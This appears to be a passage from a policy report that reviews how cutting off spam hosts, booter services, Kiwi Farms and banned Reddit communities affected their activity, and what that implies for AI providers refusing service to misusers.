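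Spam fell immediately after the cutoff. Google (2009) measured a drop of 70%, and Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past blocklists. Clayton confirmed the fall with data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, and found that different filters recorded very different changes. One filter, which rejected messages to nonexistent addresses, went from as many as 900,000 rejections a day to about 50,000.

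Cutting off McColo almost certainly caused the fall in spam that week, because the botnets started sending spam again when McColo regained a connection for a few hours through the carrier Telia. Telia then cancelled the connection. Few other cutoffs have such clear evidence of cause and effect.

Spam began to rise two weeks after the McColo shutdown and took four months to return to its old level. If it fell by 70% and then climbed steadily, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the old rate. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam sent less after the shutdown, but that the total still recovered.

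The spammers also seem to have prepared for the next cutoff. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that they were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or holding back some capacity to avoid exposing their new hosts. Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009) reports that spam fell by 30% each time when other companies disconnected 3FN and then Real Host, a large Latvian provider. It recovered in less than a month after 3FN and in two days after Real Host. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) describes "diminishing returns", which led anti-spam groups to go after the botnets themselves. Spam initially fell by the same percentage both times, so it probably recovered faster after Real Host because the spammers were better prepared, not because Real Host was less important.

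### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for about $20 a month. Many customers use them to disconnect opponents from online games, and police believe most are minors.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the effects of several attempts to disrupt this market. They counted attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that look useful to attackers and record attempts to use them. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction.

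After an operation led by Dutch police took down Webstresser, the largest booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, however, more than doubled, apparently in revenge. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses, and attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. The longest effect came in October 2016, when the hacking forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The closure took no booters offline but made them harder for customers to find, and attacks stayed 30% below the prediction for 13 weeks.

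Collier and colleagues found the unexplained drops first and matched them to events afterwards, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. They acknowledge that other causes are possible, but the differences between countries support their interpretation. For example, the Webstresser takedown had a clear effect in the United States but not in Russia, where operators and customers had less reason to fear arrest.

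Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation. The FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters on 14 December 2022, about half of those then working, and the addresses of 11 on 5 May 2023. The researchers measured attacks with two sets of honeypots, alerts from the network security company NETSCOUT and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first round and recovered within about six weeks. None of the four sources showed a clear effect from the second round. Some of the first fall may have been seasonal, because two of the sources also recorded a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

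A 30% fall lasting six weeks prevents 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, or about 3.5% of a year's total. Vu and colleagues also estimate that attacks took about six weeks to recover after the 2018 operation, while Collier and colleagues estimate ten. A 32% fall lasting ten weeks would have prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

The researchers hosted the warning page shown on seized domains, which let them watch customers look for alternatives. About a quarter of the IP addresses that reached the page were used to try more than one seized booter. After the first round of seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second round came back, and nine of them had also been seized in the first. The first round probably drove out the least committed operators, so those hit by the second were prepared for it.

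The booters that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, but the total number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters had opened or that customers had found other ways to attack. Someone who looked only at visits to the returning booters would have wrongly concluded that the operation had succeeded, and a cloud company that tracked only the customer it had suspended could make the same mistake.

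The police also tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. While it ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing and those on American targets kept rising, but the growth in Britain resumed after it ended. In 2022 the agency ran fake booters that warned people who signed up. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that customers who suspect the next booter belongs to the police may be less willing to try it.

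Payment cutoffs also drive customers away. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a booter that started taking Bitcoin after it lost access to PayPal. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched, though vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment of women, transgender people and people with disabilities, among others. Some victims have killed themselves. In August 2022 a forum member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, which led to an armed raid on her home. She started a Twitter campaign to get Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks.

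Cloudflare first argued that such decisions belonged to the courts. On 3 September, three days after publishing that position, it blocked the forum, citing an immediate threat to life and a legal process too slow to respond. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over protecting the forum and withdrew two days later. A third company, DiamWall, protected it until 15 September. Several of the roughly 15 largest networks that carry the internet's long-distance traffic later refused to carry traffic for the forum.

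For *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson collected all 10.1 million public posts on the forum from 2013 to 2022, along with messages from its Telegram channels, posts from its main rival and estimates of web traffic. They compared daily activity in the two months before Cloudflare's decision with that in the four months after it.

Visits to Kiwi Farms rose by about half at first, because the publicity made people curious. Activity fell by only about 20% after Cloudflare left, since the forum was still reachable at a Russian address. The forum went completely offline for a week in September and another in October. Members moved to Telegram during those weeks, but most returned as soon as the forum was back. Activity did not shift significantly to the rival forum. By the end of 2022, Kiwi Farms was running steadily with about half its former posts, users and visits.

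About 87% of casual members left, while about half of the core members stayed. The core made up about 9% of users and had written 80% of the posts before the disruption. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and for two weeks their posts scored more than twice as high as before on an automated measure of toxicity. Activity apparently returned to its old level some time after the study period. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether victims were safer in the meantime.

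The campaign faded partly because its supporters stopped campaigning. They posted nearly 900 tweets on the busiest day in August, but fewer than 100 a day after Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard had dropped the forum, and almost none two weeks later. The forum's owner had a stronger reason to keep going. He built his own protection against attacks, moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded and found other networks to carry its traffic. The suppliers had also left one at a time, so he had days or weeks to replace each one.

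In an earlier cutoff, in July 2021, the forum's domain registrar, DreamHost, dropped it but allowed 14 days to find another registrar. That notice let the forum move its registration without going offline.

### Communities removed from Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynist forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The study compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move, and matched some members across sites by username.

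The researchers found that both moves significantly reduced the number of posts, active users and newcomers. Average posts per member rose, but mainly because the most active members were the ones who moved. Members whom the researchers could match to Reddit accounts posted less than they had on Reddit.

The raw totals are less reassuring about posting, because a small group of devoted members produced about as much material as the larger community had. The new Incels site had 87% fewer users than the old community but about 15% more posts over the 120 days. The Donald's successor had 52% fewer users but only about 10% fewer posts. The statistical tests measure the change at the time each community moved, so they can show a sharp drop even if posting then grows quickly.

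Members of The Donald also became more hostile when writing about their opponents, while changes among the Incels were mostly insignificant. If a successor community has half the members but each does more harm, total harm may not fall.

Advance warning may partly explain why The Donald kept more of its users than r/Incels did. Reddit quarantined both communities before banning them, hiding them from search and showing visitors a warning. The Donald was quarantined for eight months, during which its members built and advertised a replacement site, while r/Incels was banned after two weeks in quarantine. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two communities, which also differed in size and purpose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms act before a harmful community is large enough to move together.

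### What makes misuse easier or harder to move

Displacement isn't inevitable, and a 2009 review of crime-prevention evaluations by Guerette and Bowers found it about as often as it found benefits spreading to nearby places. Benefits also seemed to spread after the first booter seizures in 2022, when the owner of a popular booter directory shut it down. But someone whose booter disappears can look for another from home, whereas an offline offender who moves may have to learn a new area.

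Misuse moves elsewhere more easily when other providers have spare capacity. When a large booter closes, its customers can overwhelm the smaller ones, which then stop working properly. Collier and colleagues observed that this limited displacement for a time. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large training run. A developer that loses 10,000 linked chips has to find another company with about that many free, and advanced chips are scarce. A nudify site needs so few chips that almost any provider could supply it. The spam and booter results are therefore a fair guide to small-scale misuse but probably overstate how quickly a large training run would resume. However, none of the studies covers a customer of that size, and a developer that has saved its progress may lose only the time it spends finding new chips.

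**Who a cutoff affects most.** Operators usually came back quickly, but many of their customers or casual members did not follow. Nudify sites and fraud services that depend on the public would probably lose customers in the same way. An intelligence agency searching recordings or a company copying a competitor's model has no audience to lose. Both are closer to Kiwi Farms' core members, about half of whom stayed, than to its casual members, most of whom left. The overall declines therefore probably overstate what a cutoff would achieve against them.

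A sudden cutoff works best against a customer who has not prepared for one. Kiwi Farms used its 14 days' notice to avoid any interruption, and Unit 8200 apparently used the weeks before Microsoft's decision in much the same way. Even booters that received no warning often returned within a day, because a new web address costs little and some operators had bought spares in advance. The two-day recovery after Real Host was cut off suggests that customers learn to prepare. For AI, speed should matter most when the customer has a large amount of data to move or depends on one provider's tools. It matters little when the customer can download an open-weight model.

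McColo went offline because it lost both of its internet connections on the same day. Kiwi Farms needed many suppliers, but it could replace most of them because they left at different times. Coordination among suppliers should also matter for nudify sites, which depend on several companies, but not for someone running an open-weight model at home.

Even a perfectly coordinated cutoff may not last. Vu and colleagues argue in the Kiwi Farms study that cutting off a community is unlikely to work for long unless someone also arrests, deters or exhausts the people who maintain it.

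### The risks of acting together

Coordination is easiest where only a few companies can supply what the customer needs. Large training runs are therefore the most promising case for it, but also the one where it could most harm competition. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and sell AI services of their own. If they agreed on which developers to refuse, they could keep a rival out of the market and claim they did it for safety. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could also break competition law, even if their safety concern was genuine.

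Small-scale misuse poses the opposite problem because many companies can host a deepfake site. An agreement among the largest would not threaten competition much, but it would leave out many other hosts.

A shared ban list also makes it harder for wrongly rejected customers to find another provider. Suppose each of five providers wrongly rejects 1% of innocent customers. If their mistakes were independent, all five would reject only one innocent customer in ten billion. If they all followed one list with the same error rate, all five would reject one in a hundred. Providers look for similar warning signs, so their mistakes are not independent in practice, but a shared list removes whatever protection customers get from the differences between providers.

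Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall all dropped Kiwi Farms, but they were uneasy about this kind of power and maintained that judging content was not their job. Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates in three days. It postponed the decision after someone pointed out that only one other company issued that type of certificate. Its refusal could have decided whether the forum had a secure address at all, and it preferred to wait for the police.

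Court orders would give customers more protection, but Vu and colleagues expect that obtaining them against one supplier after another would take months, while private companies can act in hours. In an emergency, people could die during that delay. A provider could suspend the customer temporarily and let a court or an independent reviewer decide whether to impose a lasting, industry-wide ban.

Email blocklists are an example of looser coordination. Spamhaus publishes its lists, but each email provider decides whether to use them. The British provider in Clayton's study applied a blacklist to only some of its customers' mail. AI companies could likewise each decide how to act on the warnings they already share. Customers would need to be told about a warning and have a way to challenge it, and the warning would need to expire unless someone renewed it with new evidence. Corrections would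 have to reach every company that had received the warning.

This would be slower than an automatic ban, and a determined offender could use the extra time to move again. For active attacks and credible signs of mass harm, providers could agree to freeze an account as soon as they are warned, then check the evidence within a day or two. For lesser breaches, the harm of shutting an innocent customer out of the whole market is usually too great to justify more than sharing the evidence.
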